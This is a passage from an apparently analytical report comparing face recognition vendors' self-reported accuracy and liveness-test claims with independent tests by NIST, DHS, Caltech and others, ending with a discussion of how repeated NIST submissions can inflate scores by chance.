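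The panelists came through the founders' contacts. Lippman said that Clearview's cofounder Richard Schwartz, whom he knew from Schwartz's days as a newspaper editor, had introduced him to the company, and Cassimatis said he had met Ton-That through a mutual friend. Both said they worked unpaid. Renn did not reply to the reporters. None of this suggests dishonesty, and an expert panel paid by the company could have produced the same report. The weakness was in the test's design. Someone used to testing search systems would probably have caught it, because the ISO/IEC standard requires such tests to include people who are not in the database.

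In January 2020, after the ACLU complained, Clearview AI removed the group's name from its website but kept the claim that independent experts had certified its accuracy. Clearview sent the panel's report to Senator Edward Markey, one of the 28 members of Congress whom Rekognition had falsely matched. The company had earlier advertised 98.6% accuracy on MegaFace, a public benchmark from the University of Washington. It told BuzzFeed News that nobody outside the company had verified that figure and declined to release the results. It later submitted its software to NIST.

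### FaceTec's own numbers

FaceTec sells software that checks whether a live person is in front of a phone and whether their face matches an earlier one. The software builds a three-dimensional model of the face, called a FaceMap, from 60 to 180 video frames taken as the phone moves closer. In a paper that "self-certifies" its accuracy, FaceTec (2022) claimed a false acceptance (false match) rate of 1 in 125 million with a false rejection (false non-match) rate below 0.99%. FaceTec supplied the faces, chose the threshold and scoring method, and published the result, which three named members of its technical staff vouch for.

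Parts of FaceTec's method are sound. The company kept the people in its test set out of its training set, included users in over 180 countries with their own devices and lighting, and reported both error rates together. The test involved about 4 billion impostor comparisons. A false acceptance rate of 1 in 125 million would produce about 32 false acceptances, just enough to satisfy the rule of 30.

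But the comparisons are far from independent. FaceTec does not give the number of people in the test set. If it compared every FaceMap with every other, 4 billion comparisons would require about 90,000 FaceMaps, or about 15,000 people at the company's average of six each. That many people would form about 110 million different pairs, fewer than the 125 million in the claim. A few unusually similar pairs of people could change such a rate substantially. This estimate is rough, and FaceTec could settle it by publishing the number of people.

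The main table also has errors that an outside reviewer would probably have caught. Two of the false acceptance rates have digits missing. The false rejection rate is 0.29% at a false acceptance rate of what seems to be 1 in 70 million, but falls to 0.25% at the stricter 1 in 95 million. That can't happen with one matcher and one set of pictures, because raising the threshold never reduces rejections. Either one of the figures is wrong or FaceTec mixed results from different tests.

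FaceTec compares itself with others using a measure it invented, "Overall Performance", which combines the two error rates and which the company describes as approximate. By this measure, its software is more than 86 times better than the leading algorithm in NIST's table. However, the two tests used different people and pictures, and NIST compares people of the same sex while FaceTec compares everyone with everyone. If men and women almost never match each other, this difference alone cuts FaceTec's false acceptance rate roughly in half. FaceTec also ran two free algorithms on its own data, which is a fairer comparison, but it did not run a leading competitor's. FaceTec's comparison table also lists its software as 125,000 times better than a US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) rule, which is a legal minimum and not a product.

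FaceTec's staff looked through the errors by hand for signs of bias and saw no pattern. A pattern would be hard to see in a few dozen errors, and the company gives no error rates by group.

The paper said that a British certification body, A.C.C.S., would start a public test with 10,000 to 20,000 people in the second quarter of 2022 and that FaceTec would add the results. FaceTec (2025) lists outside tests year by year and includes no such test. It does include a smaller test of a different product, which matches a selfie to the photograph on an identity document. FaceTec (2023) claims a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000 for this product at level 6. The laboratory BixeLab measured 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, at what appears to be the same setting, which is five times the claimed rate. BixeLab also found that the software rejected 2.21% of genuine users, fewer than FaceTec's own figure of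 4% for good scans. BixeLab tested only 1,002 people, but at that rate it saw about 50 false matches, enough for a fair estimate. Its *Final Analysis Report*, written for another company, BRYK, and marked commercial in confidence, refers to "the high FMRs" (false match rates). FaceTec deserves some credit for posting it anyway.

### Two short accounts of Amazon's software

AWS publishes "service cards" that explain what its AI products are for. The card for Rekognition face matching (AWS, 2024) reports an evaluation by iBeta, a commercial testing laboratory. The test pictures were divided into six groups by skin tone and sex, and the similarity threshold was 95. In every group, Rekognition matched at least 99.97185% of pairs showing the same person, a false non-match rate of at most about 1 in 3,500. It rejected at least 99.99988% of pairs showing different people, a false match rate of at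 most about 1 in 830,000.

Reporting the worst group is better practice than reporting an average. But the pictures were sharp, well lit and unobstructed, and AWS does not say who chose them, who paid for the test, or how many people and comparisons it included. By the rule of 30, measuring an FMR of 1 in 830,000 takes about 25 million non-mated comparisons, so readers cannot tell whether iBeta made enough.

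The card covers database searches as well as one-to-one checks, and AWS mentions collections of millions of people, but the card gives error rates only for pairs of images. If the FMR of 1 in 830,000 held for every comparison, a search of a million people for someone not among them would return at least one stranger about 70% of the time. AWS warns that no single data set gives an absolute picture of performance. It recommends that customers test the service on their own images, and they will learn more from that than from the card.

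The other account came from Novetta, a consultancy that works mainly for the US government. In a press release, Novetta (2017) announced that Rekognition had correctly identified about 90% of people "against relatively small databases". It also said that Rekognition's errors in enrolling faces were about a tenth of those of other cloud services, and that Amazon had tuned the software to avoid false positives even if that meant more misses. The announcement, which offered the full paper as a separate download, gives no gallery size or threshold, so the 90% can't be compared with other figures.

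It is not clear who paid for this work. Neither Novetta nor ID Tech Wire, a trade publication that covered the release, names a client or funder. Amazon had little reason to pay for a finding that its software missed one person in ten, though it might have liked the comparison with its rivals. Novetta, a consultancy, had its own reason to do the work, since it sold testing and analysis to agencies that were considering such software. Without evidence that Amazon designed, paid for or controlled the work, it would be wrong to call this a vendor-run test.

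### Paying a laboratory to attack the product

For presentation attack detection (PAD), vendors commonly pay a laboratory to try to fool the software. One of the best-known laboratories, iBeta, is accredited through a program run by NIST. Under that program, NIST approves the laboratory's procedures but does not test the products.

iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* sets out the rules. iBeta's staff make fakes from photographs, videos or casts of willing volunteers, using about six types of attack. The budget depends on the level the vendor has signed up for:

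| Level | Time per type of attack | Materials | Attacks that may succeed | Genuine users the product may reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | Up to $30 | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 days | Up to $300 | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | 7 days | Hyper-realistic masks, special settings | 5% | 10% |

For each type of attack, the tester aims for 150 attacks, with a genuine attempt after every three. Amazon's liveness product stopped all 750 attacks, of five types, in a Level 2 test on one model of phone, according to iBeta's letter (2023). The format has hardly changed since. Borgstrom (2026), iBeta's director of biometrics, reported that a Verigram product stopped all 900 attacks at Level 1.

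No successes in 900 attacks suggests a success rate below 0.33%. Each type of attack was tried only 150 times, so the limit for any one type is 2%, and the true rate could be higher because the tester repeatedly presents similar fakes to the same software. A fraudster needs just one type that works, and can spend more than $30 on it.

The letters also leave out how often the product rejected genuine users. Both state that iBeta calculated this rate and included it in the final report, which iBeta did not publish with them. Any liveness check can stop more attacks by being stricter with everyone, but it will then reject more genuine users too. Under iBeta's 15% limit, Verigram's product could have rejected 45 of 300 genuine attempts and still passed. A buyer who sees "0%" in the letter can therefore tell only that the product rejected no more than about one genuine attempt in seven. iBeta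 originally set no limit, then introduced one of 20% and later lowered it to 15%.

Failures stay private, and iBeta posts a letter only with the vendor's written consent. iBeta (2021) noted that its list is incomplete because some clients choose not to post even a pass. Clients may also retry twice after failing the preliminary review and once after failing the test itself, according to *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a Biometric Update post that iBeta sponsored. A product that lets through 0.2% of attacks has about a 17% chance of stopping all 900 in one test, and about a 30% chance of doing so at least once in two tests, even if the vendor changes nothing. The public sees the same letter whether the product passed on the first attempt or the second. Retries are meant to let vendors fix flaws between attempts, and a vendor that does so has made a better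 product.

Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* quotes an iBeta executive as saying that "several companies" were still trying to pass Level 3 when the British company Yoti became the first to do so. He did not name them. By mid-July 2026, iBeta's list showed two more passes at that level, by Incode and Shufti Pro. The list does not include failures.

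A letter from the testing laboratory iBeta covers one version of the software, and iBeta warns buyers that older or newer versions may not comply. In 2024 iBeta published 46 letters for 36 companies, but Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing reaches record numbers* found no company that had announced retesting a system that had already passed. The same article notes that people often mistake a pass for a certification. iBeta itself used the word "certification" until an audit corrected it in March 2019.

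These tests don't have to be secret, and the same laboratory, iBeta, has also worked under rules that require a public report. The DEA sets such rules for the biometric checks that doctors can use to sign electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs. *PreFace and Nexa|Face DEA EPCS Biometric Subsystem Certification Test Report* (Audette, 2017) describes iBeta's test of face matching software from the company Aware. It gives the threshold, the phones used and the finding, with 95% confidence, that the FMR was no higher than 1 in 1,000. The certificate expires after two years. The detailed results still went only to Aware, which could pass them on, and iBeta kept the test data. Aware had also bought a pre-certification test from iBeta, which gave it a chance to find problems before the test whose report would be public.

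### A reward for breaking it

FaceTec also offers to pay for attacks that work. It opened its Spoof Bounty Program in the fall of 2019 and expanded it in 2020 to cover attacks that bypass the camera, such as feeding a deepfake video straight into the app. Biometric Update's *FaceTec triples scope and payout in Spoof Bounty* reported that the total bounty had risen from $200,000 to $600,000 and that, by the company's count, about 10,000 people had taken part. In November 2025 FaceTec wrote that no one had claimed a bounty in over five years.

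FaceTec's test gives attackers more freedom to choose their methods than any other vendor-run test, but FaceTec controls almost everything else. An attack must be new and repeatable, and it must work on the latest version inside accounts that FaceTec provides. An attack that FaceTec has already patched earns nothing, although customers who haven't updated may still be exposed to it. FaceTec evaluates the claims and says they require independent verification, but it does not name the verifier or say how many claims it has rejected.

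The absence of winners is some evidence that the product resists spoofing, because the prize is large enough to attract skilled people, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. The company reported 35,000 attacks in the first nine months, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec biometric liveness detection spoof bounty program expands to five levels*, but its counts do not separate professionals with custom masks from curious visitors holding up photographs. A criminal with a working method may also earn more by using it on a bank than by reporting it.

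### Who could hold back a bad result

| Test | Who chose the pictures or attacks | Who set the threshold and the measure | Who could hold back a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview's panel | The panel chose the people, Clearview supplied the gallery | Clearview fixed the threshold, the panel scored the top two results | Clearview or the panel |
| FaceTec's accuracy papers | FaceTec | FaceTec | FaceTec |
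| Amazon's service card | Not stated | Not stated | AWS |
| Novetta's report | Not stated, presumably Novetta | Not stated, presumably Novetta | Novetta or any client |
| iBeta's letters | iBeta | The vendor set the threshold, iBeta followed the ISO/IEC standard for the measure | The vendor |
| FaceTec's bounty | The participants | FaceTec | FaceTec, unless the finder goes public |

None of these arrangements is known to require anyone to publish a failure. The published results will therefore include good scores from both good products and mediocre ones that happened to score well, and readers can't tell how many tests went badly. Using an outside tester doesn't solve this. iBeta is more independent of its clients than FaceTec's engineers are of FaceTec, and its staff know far more about testing than Clearview's panel did, but failures in its tests can also go unpublished.

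### What vendors can test before anyone else

There is still a good case for these tests, partly because they were available before the government's. iBeta was testing liveness products in 2018, and FaceTec's bounty began in 2019. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test* reported that NIST's first test of such software, in 2023, covered 82 algorithms. For customers who had to choose a product before then, a laboratory letter was better evidence than a brochure. FaceTec makes a similar complaint about the laboratories, arguing that the standard iBeta uses leaves out deepfakes and video injection, which can be repeated cheaply against thousands of accounts. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but the standard does cover only physical fakes. Its bounty included injection attacks in 2020, while the first laboratory test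 of them that it lists dates from 2025.

A vendor can also test the product as sold. NIST runs matching algorithms on stored photographs and has no collection of FaceTec's three-dimensional FaceMaps, so it can't test the product FaceTec's customers buy. FaceTec's data come from thousands of phone models in whatever light the users had. FaceTec also claims that NIST's pictures contain no difficult lighting, but that doesn't fit NIST's border and kiosk sets. A bank considering the software can go further and test it on its own customers, as AWS recommends for Rekognition.

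Only Clearview could search its 2.8 billion internet images with the system that police officers use. NIST's largest published gallery of mugshots holds 12 million people. Clearview could have run each legislator's search twice, once with the full database and once after removing every picture of that person. The second run would have measured false alarms at full scale, and it would have required another 834 searches and some work to find the pictures.

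## What happens when a vendor's claim meets an independent test?

A handful of companies have made public accuracy claims that can be compared with an independent test. A gap between the claim and the test result doesn't by itself show that the company misled anyone. The tester may have used a different version of the software, a different task or different images, and each of these can change the error rate a lot.

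### IntelliVision and the Federal Trade Commission

IntelliVision, based in San Jose, California, sells face recognition software that its parent company has built into home security panels. Residents register their faces and later scan them to get in. From late 2018, IntelliVision's website advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", had been trained on millions of faces, and had anti-spoofing technology that no photo or video could fool. In presentations to trade customers, the company claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

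In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, challenged all of these claims in a complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. The complaint cited NIST's tests of algorithms that IntelliVision had submitted in 2019, 2022 and 2023. As of December 19, 2023, none of them was among the 100 best by false non-match rate, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The "millions of faces" were pictures of about 100,000 people and variants that IntelliVision had generated from those pictures.

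The FTC called the claims about accuracy and training false or misleading. It had less to prove on the claims about bias and spoofing, because it alleged only that they were either false or unsupported when IntelliVision made them. It cited no outside test of the anti-spoofing technology, and said only that IntelliVision's own testing could not support a claim that allowed no exceptions.

The NIST ranking is only a loose test of IntelliVision's claim. A panel that compares a face with a few registered residents does something close to verification, the task NIST ranked. But the FTC does not say whether NIST tested the versions inside the panels, and NIST's photographs don't come from home security cameras. Ranking outside the top 100 doesn't necessarily mean a bad score either, since NIST's verification table covered 396 algorithms in March 2023. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured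 for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* adds that the company's 2022 search algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two categories. Still, "one of the highest" is a claim about rank, and NIST's table was the best public evidence on rank. IntelliVision had no testing of its own that contradicted it.

The FTC finalized its order in January 2025 after a 5–0 vote. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bars IntelliVision for 20 years from advertising the accuracy, lack of bias or spoof resistance of its face recognition software without "competent and reliable testing." The FTC defines this as testing that is based on the expertise of professionals in the field, is conducted and evaluated objectively by qualified people, and uses a method that experts generally accept as giving accurate results. IntelliVision may do the testing itself.

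The order is stricter about records. IntelliVision must document the date, method and result of every test, the number of images and the number of different people in them, any technique it used to alter the images, and anything that contradicts the results. FaceTec's accuracy paper would not meet that standard because it leaves out the number of people. But the records stay in IntelliVision's files unless the FTC asks for them, so buyers won't see them. Each breach of the order can cost up to $51,744, according to Biometric Update.

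The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) denies that the FTC was defining an unbiased system as one with equal error rates for every group. That is one possible meaning, but others depend on what the developers intended, how hard they tried to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects something real that nobody could remove at a reasonable cost. Ferguson thought the choice between these meanings was open to philosophical and political dispute. But IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without saying which meaning it had in mind, so it had to be able to support every reasonable one, including equal error rates.

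Hardly any vendor could claim zero bias on that reading, because NIST has found differences between groups in most of the algorithms it has tested. Under Ferguson's argument, a vendor could still make a narrower claim, such as a maximum ratio between the false match rates of men and women at a stated threshold, and would then need evidence only for that claim.

### Clearview's results at NIST

Two years after its panel of outsiders reported 100% accuracy, Clearview AI sent its software to NIST. In the verification results of October 2021, the software ranked 11th on mugshots and in the top five in every other category, with accuracy above 99% for all demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*.

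These were very good results on a task that Clearview's customers don't use it for, since police search its database instead of comparing pairs of pictures. Asked about this, chief executive Hoan Ton-That gave two reasonable explanations. When Clearview began its submission, NIST still required software to pass the verification test before entering the search test, and by the time NIST dropped that rule in August, the company had already committed itself. He also said that only the verification test broke results down by race. He added that Clearview was still "in the process of rolling out" the tested algorithm, so at least some police searches were using a version that NIST had not tested.

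The search results followed in November 2021. Clearview did best in investigation mode, which uses no threshold. It came second at matching kiosk pictures with visa photographs and placed in the top ten in five other categories, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing*. Clearview AI announced that the tests had confirmed its "superior accuracy" and that it ranked first in the United States. SenseTime, a Chinese company, had the best overall result. Investigation mode is close to how police use the product, so this time the test measured the task that the claim was about.

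Clearview submitted a newer algorithm in June 2024. NIST searched a gallery of 1.6 million people with it and published these miss rates:

| Pictures searched | No threshold: Clearview | Best | Rank | False alarms held to 0.3%: Clearview | Best | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot, frontal | 0.08% | 0.04% | 66 of 547 | 0.23% | 0.05% | 84 of 547 |
| Mugshot, side view | 4.42% | 3.90% | 20 of 478 | 12.87% | 4.60% | 40 of 477 |
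| Visa with border | 0.12% | 0.08% | 20 of 429 | 0.64% | 0.13% | 59 of 428 |
| Visa with kiosk | 4.91% | 3.43% | 58 of 380 | 6.61% | 4.43% | 31 of 380 |

The columns without a threshold measure roughly what Clearview's panel measured in 2019, which is whether the software can find a person who is in the database. At a miss rate of 0.08%, the panel's 834 searches would produce 0.7 errors on average, and about half of such tests would end with a perfect score. The panel's result is therefore quite believable for frontal portraits, although the benchmark used a newer algorithm and a gallery far smaller than the panel's 2.8 billion images. The result would not hold for faces seen from the side, where Clearview's algorithm misses about one person in 23.

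NIST's results with a threshold account for false alarms, which the panel left out. When NIST allows only three false alarms in every thousand searches for people who aren't in the gallery, Clearview's algorithm misses between four and five times as many people as the best one, on both frontal mugshots and border pictures. The algorithm is still good, but its lead over most of the field is smaller when false alarms count. No one has measured how often a search of Clearview's full database returns a stranger.

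### Amazon against the MIT audit

In January 2019 Amazon disputed an audit from the MIT Media Lab, Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing*. The auditors had tested how well face analysis software from five companies could label people as male or female, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Amazon's software mislabeled 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

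Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, replied in a blog post. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, he made three objections:

- **Task.** Face analysis, which guesses a person's sex or age, is a separate service from face matching, with different technology and training data.
- **Version.** Amazon had released a new version in November, after the one in the audit.
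- **Threshold.** The published information did not give the confidence threshold, which Amazon said should be 99% for police work.

Amazon also ran two tests of its own. It found no significant difference in how accurately the software classified sex in the first, which used 12,000 images of people from six ethnicities. In the second, it compared pictures from parliamentary websites with MegaFace, the public collection of faces on which Clearview had advertised its accuracy. Rekognition returned no false matches at a threshold of 99%.

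Wood was right that labeling a face as female and matching two faces are different tasks, and that an error rate for one doesn't apply to the other. News stories that treated the audit as evidence about police searches went too far. But for the same reason, Amazon's second test, which measured matching, could not refute a finding about classification. A 99% threshold is also almost guaranteed to make false matches rare, and Amazon didn't report how many genuine matches it rejected.

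The first test does address the audit's finding. If Amazon divided the 12,000 images evenly, each ethnicity had about 2,000, and an error rate of 31% among the women in one group would have produced hundreds of mistakes. That is too many to miss by chance, so either the new version was much better or the pictures were easier. Amazon chose the pictures and did not release them, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

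Wood also said that NIST's test did not suit Amazon because it evaluated a single model in isolation, whereas Rekognition combined several models and data processing systems that could not be separated. He offered to work with NIST on a test that could handle such a system.

### Five cloud services, tested from outside

Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) at the California Institute of Technology later found a way to test such services without their owners' help. For *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, they bought ordinary subscriptions to Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand and Tencent, got free access to Verigram, and tested all five on verification.

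They searched the web for pictures of 80 celebrities and 2,755 athletes from the Tokyo Olympics. They used only pictures published in the previous 12 months, which a service was less likely to have trained on. After filtering, they had about 2,200 pictures of celebrities and 58,600 of athletes.

A web search for a name also returns other people, so the researchers used the services' own scores to work out which faces were the right ones. For each name, each service scored every pair of faces that the search found. Pictures of one person score high against each other and low against the rest, so they form a block in a grid of all the scores. The researchers used the grid's leading eigenvector to find the faces in the largest block, which they took to be the person they had searched for. They then labeled each face by a vote among the five services and used the labels to compute false match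 and false non-match rates.

The services under test help produce the labels used to score them. If no service can group a name's pictures together, that name is dropped, which makes all five services look slightly better. To check the labels, one of the researchers spent 200 hours labeling the faces by hand. The automatic labels agreed with the hand labels for about 99.5% of the celebrity pictures and 97.8% of the athlete pictures, and the services ranked in the same order with either set of labels. Luxand and Face++ were clearly less accurate than the other three. Verigram did best on celebrities, and Amazon was slightly ahead of it on athletes. Every service did worse on athletes, who wear goggles and grimace in their pictures.

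Amazon and Verigram, the two most accurate services, had markedly higher error rates for Asian women among the celebrities, but AWS's service card for Rekognition reports very low error rates in all six of its groups. Both findings can be true because the card groups people by skin tone and sex. Asian women are therefore spread across several groups along with many other women, and a problem specific to them could be missed in the averages. The pictures also differ, since AWS used sharp, well-lit portraits. But the celebrity list has only ten Asian women, and the athletes showed a different pattern. Knott and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent bias probably comes from the test pictures.

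They also compare their method with NIST's. NIST has better pictures and labels, but not every vendor submits software, NIST does not test cloud services, and outsiders can't check its secret images for flaws. Anyone can repeat the Caltech test on the services customers buy, but it works only where those services are already accurate enough to label the pictures.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

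Banks and government agencies increasingly let people prove who they are from home by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the three steps of that process in the Remote Identity Validation Rally at its Maryland Test Facility. DHS set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal for each measure. It published the results in early 2026 with vendors listed under aliases, and some vendors then said which aliases were theirs.

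DHS tested 16 systems that match a selfie to a document, using 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. The threshold was a false non-match rate of at most 5% and a false match rate of at most 0.05%, and the goal was at most 1% and 0.01%. Systems also had to process nearly all of the pictures. Ten systems met every threshold and five met every goal, while three rejected more than half of genuine users on at least some phones, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

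DHS also measured how often the systems falsely matched people of similar age, sex and race, the error that would let a thief use a lookalike's license. For the median system, these false matches were 11 times as common as those between random people, and only seven of the 16 systems stayed within acceptable limits.

Several vendors advertised their results, and in this track their claims were mostly accurate. Incode (2026) correctly said that it was one of the five that met every goal. The identity verification company Shufti, another of the five, cited 50 false matches in 250,000 lookalike comparisons as "strong impostor resistance". That is 0.02%, twice DHS's goal for random impostors. In *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, Paravision reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, against 60 to 146 for the other four. Paravision was also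 the only one of the five to keep its false match rate below 0.01% for lookalikes.

The systems did poorly at checking documents. Of seven systems, five accepted more fake documents than the threshold allowed, and four rejected too many genuine ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

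Incode's account of this track is misleading, perhaps by accident. It claims the "lowest document fraud rate (DFRR)" of all the systems, but DFRR stands for document false rejection rate, the share of genuine documents that a system turns away. Incode did have the lowest DFRR, at 0.6%. Its system also accepted 13.79% of the fakes, while the best one, from Microblink, accepted 0.88%, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. A reader who took "document fraud rate" at face value would wrongly conclude that DHS found Incode's system the best at catching fakes.

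DHS tested 18 liveness systems, which are meant to detect spoofs, with 645 volunteers. Six were active, meaning DHS tested the whole capture process with live users, and 12 were passive and judged pictures taken beforehand. The attacks ranged from printed photographs (class A) through masks and cutouts (class B) to fakes that need specialized equipment (class C). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only two systems met every threshold, a passive one from Paravision and an active one from Idemia Public Security. Eleven of the 12 passive systems let through too many attacks.

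Three of the participants also advertise passes from the testing laboratory iBeta, with no successful attacks and no rejected users:

| Vendor | iBeta result | Attacks accepted in the Rally | Genuine users rejected in the Rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (active) | 0% and 0% at Levels 1 and 2 | 0% | 3.4% on Android, 6% on iPhones |
| Paravision (passive) | 0% and 0% at Level 2 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
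| Incode (passive) | 0% and 0% at Level 3 | About 14% | Under 5% |

The figure for Incode is an estimate based on two vendors' claims. Incode says it accepted the second-smallest share of attacks among the passive systems, and Paravision (2026) says the runner-up's error rate was eight times Paravision's 1.7%.

Paravision's two results don't conflict, since an iBeta pass is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2% for any one type of attack. Incode's results can't be explained that way, because a system that let through 14% of attacks of some type would have less than a one in a billion chance of stopping all of iBeta's roughly 150 attempts. The software or the attacks must have differed between the tests, and probably both did. Incode says it retrained its models between the two tests, which were two or three months apart. It also points out that DHS publishes the error rate for the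 worst type of attack, so a system can stop nearly everything else and still score badly. That rate still matters, because a fraudster would choose the type that works.

Identy.io's claim about attacks held up. In *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company says its system was the only one of the 18 to accept no attacks. The laboratory's 0% rate of rejected users did not hold up, because Identy.io missed the 5% threshold on iPhones. The company still wrote that its security had not come "at the expense of convenience". A larger and more varied group of volunteers is the most likely reason for the difference in rejection rates.

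Other announcements were true but selective. Aware said that its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B and that its passive system blocked every attack in class C (Biometric Update, *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*). But the passive system missed the threshold for attacks, and by elimination the active one did too, presumably because of class C. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) correctly said that it had the only active system to meet every threshold, but it also claimed "unmatched spoof resistance". However, its system accepted 3.3% of attacks, more than Paravision's or Identy.io's. IDEMIA reworded the press release a week after publishing it but kept that claim.

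Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* compares an iBeta pass to the safety mark on an electrical appliance, and the Rally to a consumer magazine that ranks the appliances. The comparison is fair, though Paravision did very well in the Rally and so has an interest in recommending it.

### Yoti's age estimates

The British company Yoti sells software that estimates a person's age from a selfie, for example to keep children off adult websites. Yoti publishes the software's mean absolute error, which is the average number of years by which the estimate is off in either direction. NIST and ACCS, a British certification body, have each tested several versions of the software.

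Yoti (2025) reports that its September 2024 model had an error on 18-year-olds of 1.2 years in Yoti's own test, 1.1 in the ACCS test and 2.63 in NIST's. All three tests used the same version and task, so the difference comes from the people and pictures. ACCS used phone pictures, and NIST used visa photographs from US consular offices in Mexico.

Yoti's explanation is that it trains its model mainly on closely cropped selfies of 720 by 800 pixels, while NIST's application photographs are 300 by 300. The ACCS result supports this. Yoti's own test set of about 120,000 pictures comes from users of the same app that supplies its training data, so the pictures probably resemble the training data more than a new customer's would. ACCS's figure is a useful check on that, and it was slightly lower than Yoti's.

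The choice of test pictures greatly affects the age cutoff a shop needs. Suppose a shop wants its software to pass no more than 1% of 17-year-olds. By Yoti's figures, it can do this by asking for identification from everyone whose estimated age is under 23. By NIST's, the cutoff has to be 28 with mugshots and 32 with application photographs, so many more adults would have to show identification. Yoti publishes these NIST figures next to its own, which few vendors do, but it does not say which version of the model they apply to.

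NIST's results have also been good for Yoti. In NIST's first round, Yoti's model had an error of 2.495 years for ages 13 to 16, the lowest of six developers, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Its September 2024 model cut this to 1.88 years. NIST later measured an error of 1.71 years for a newer version on sharp mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30. Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, said this validated the company's in-house tests, Biometric Update reported in *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. The result supports him for young men with good pictures. But for women of the same age, the figures Yoti published in 2025 still showed a larger error on NIST's mugshots (3.8 years) than on Yoti's own pictures (2.5 years).

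### How close the comparisons were

| Claim and outside test | Same version? | Same task? | Same kind of pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision and NIST | Not stated | Nearly | No |
| Clearview's 2019 panel and NIST's search test | No | Yes, without a threshold | No, and a far smaller gallery |
| Amazon's own tests and the MIT audit | No | Only for classifying sex | Not stated |
| Amazon's service card and the Caltech test | Not stated | Yes | No |
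| iBeta and the Rally | No for Incode, not stated for the others | Yes | No, different fakes and volunteers |
| Yoti and NIST | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yoti and ACCS | Yes | Yes | Yes, phone pictures |

Only ACCS matched Yoti on all three counts, and its figure was close to Yoti's. When NIST tested the same model on visa photographs, the error more than doubled. A twofold gap between a vendor's figure and NIST's is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, but good evidence that the vendor's figure won't hold for a buyer whose pictures look like NIST's.

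Vendors were most often right when they gave an error rate for a defined task, as Paravision did for lookalikes, Identy.io for attacks and Yoti for phone selfies. Amazon was also right that the MIT audit had not tested face matching. Most of the claims that failed were superlative or absolute, such as having "zero bias", being among the most accurate on the market, or offering unmatched resistance to spoofing. No single test could have supported these claims, and a buyer can discount them without looking up any results.

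These cases probably make vendors look better than they are, since most became public only because a company chose to publicize its result. The three companies whose systems rejected more than half of genuine users in the Rally have not identified themselves, so nobody can compare their advertising with DHS's measurements.

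## Can the government benchmark be gamed?

Comparing vendors' claims with NIST's results makes sense only if a developer can't easily get a NIST score that overstates its product's accuracy. A developer might try to do this in several ways, and NIST has rules against most of them. One way, getting lucky over many attempts, involves no dishonesty.

### Repeated submissions

A developer that submits repeated versions learns from each result which changes raised its score. Some of those changes make the software better at recognizing faces, while others only help on NIST's photographs. In NIST's FAQ, Grother and colleagues write that submissions are restricted to "limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data" and to save computing time.

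The limit on submissions has become stricter. *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) allowed two submissions at the start and then one every three months. By November 2019 developers had to wait four months between submissions, and they still do, although NIST reserves the right to change the interval at any time.

Even at that pace, a developer can make many attempts. Developers number the libraries they send to NIST consecutively from 000, so an algorithm's name shows how many its maker had sent by then. Neurotechnology-021 is that company's 22nd, and Paravision (2025) advertised results for paravision-018, its 19th by this numbering. Fewer may have received scores, because the count includes libraries that crashed and were repaired and resubmitted. Most developers have made far fewer attempts. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification* counted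 702 submissions by 255 providers in March 2023, an average of fewer than three each.

Suppose a developer sends NIST nine algorithms over two years and eight months. All nine have a true false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.2%, so none is better than the others, and NIST tests each on 100,000 mated pairs. On average an algorithm will miss 200 pairs, but the actual number varies by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

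√(0.002 × 0.998 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.00014,

or 0.014 percentage points, about 14 misses. The best of nine random draws lies on average about 1.5 standard errors from the mean. The luckiest submission will therefore show about 179 misses, and the developer can advertise an FNMR of 0.18%.

The size of the effect depends on the number of pairs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) report around 10,000 mated comparisons for visa photographs and a million for mugshots in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*.

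| Mated pairs | Standard error at an FNMR of 0.2% | Average gain for the best of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.045 points | 0.066 points |
| 100,000 | 0.014 points | 0.021 points |
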